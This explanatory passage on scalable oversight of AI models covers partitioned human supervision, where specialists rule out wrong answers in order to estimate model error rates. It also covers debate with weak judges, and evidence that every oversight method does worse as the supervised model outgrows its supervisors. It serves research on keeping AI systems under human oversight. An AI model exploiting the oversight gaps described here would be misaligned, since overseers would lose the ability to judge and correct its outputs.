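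Specialists can also rule out answers when none of them can identify the right one. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgements to evaluate models on financial and medical questions. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%, because each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out. But if specialists rule out only the most obviously wrong option, the model will rarely pick it, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

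Cotra expects that methods which work across several fields and levels of human ability would probably keep working when a model becomes slightly better than the best experts. That is plausible for a small gap. For larger gaps, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

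A developer can measure this decline in its own field before it becomes a problem by having specialists, new graduates and second-year students each supervise the same model on questions with known answers. If accuracy falls sharply from one group to the next, the specialists' accuracy will probably fall just as sharply when they supervise a better model.
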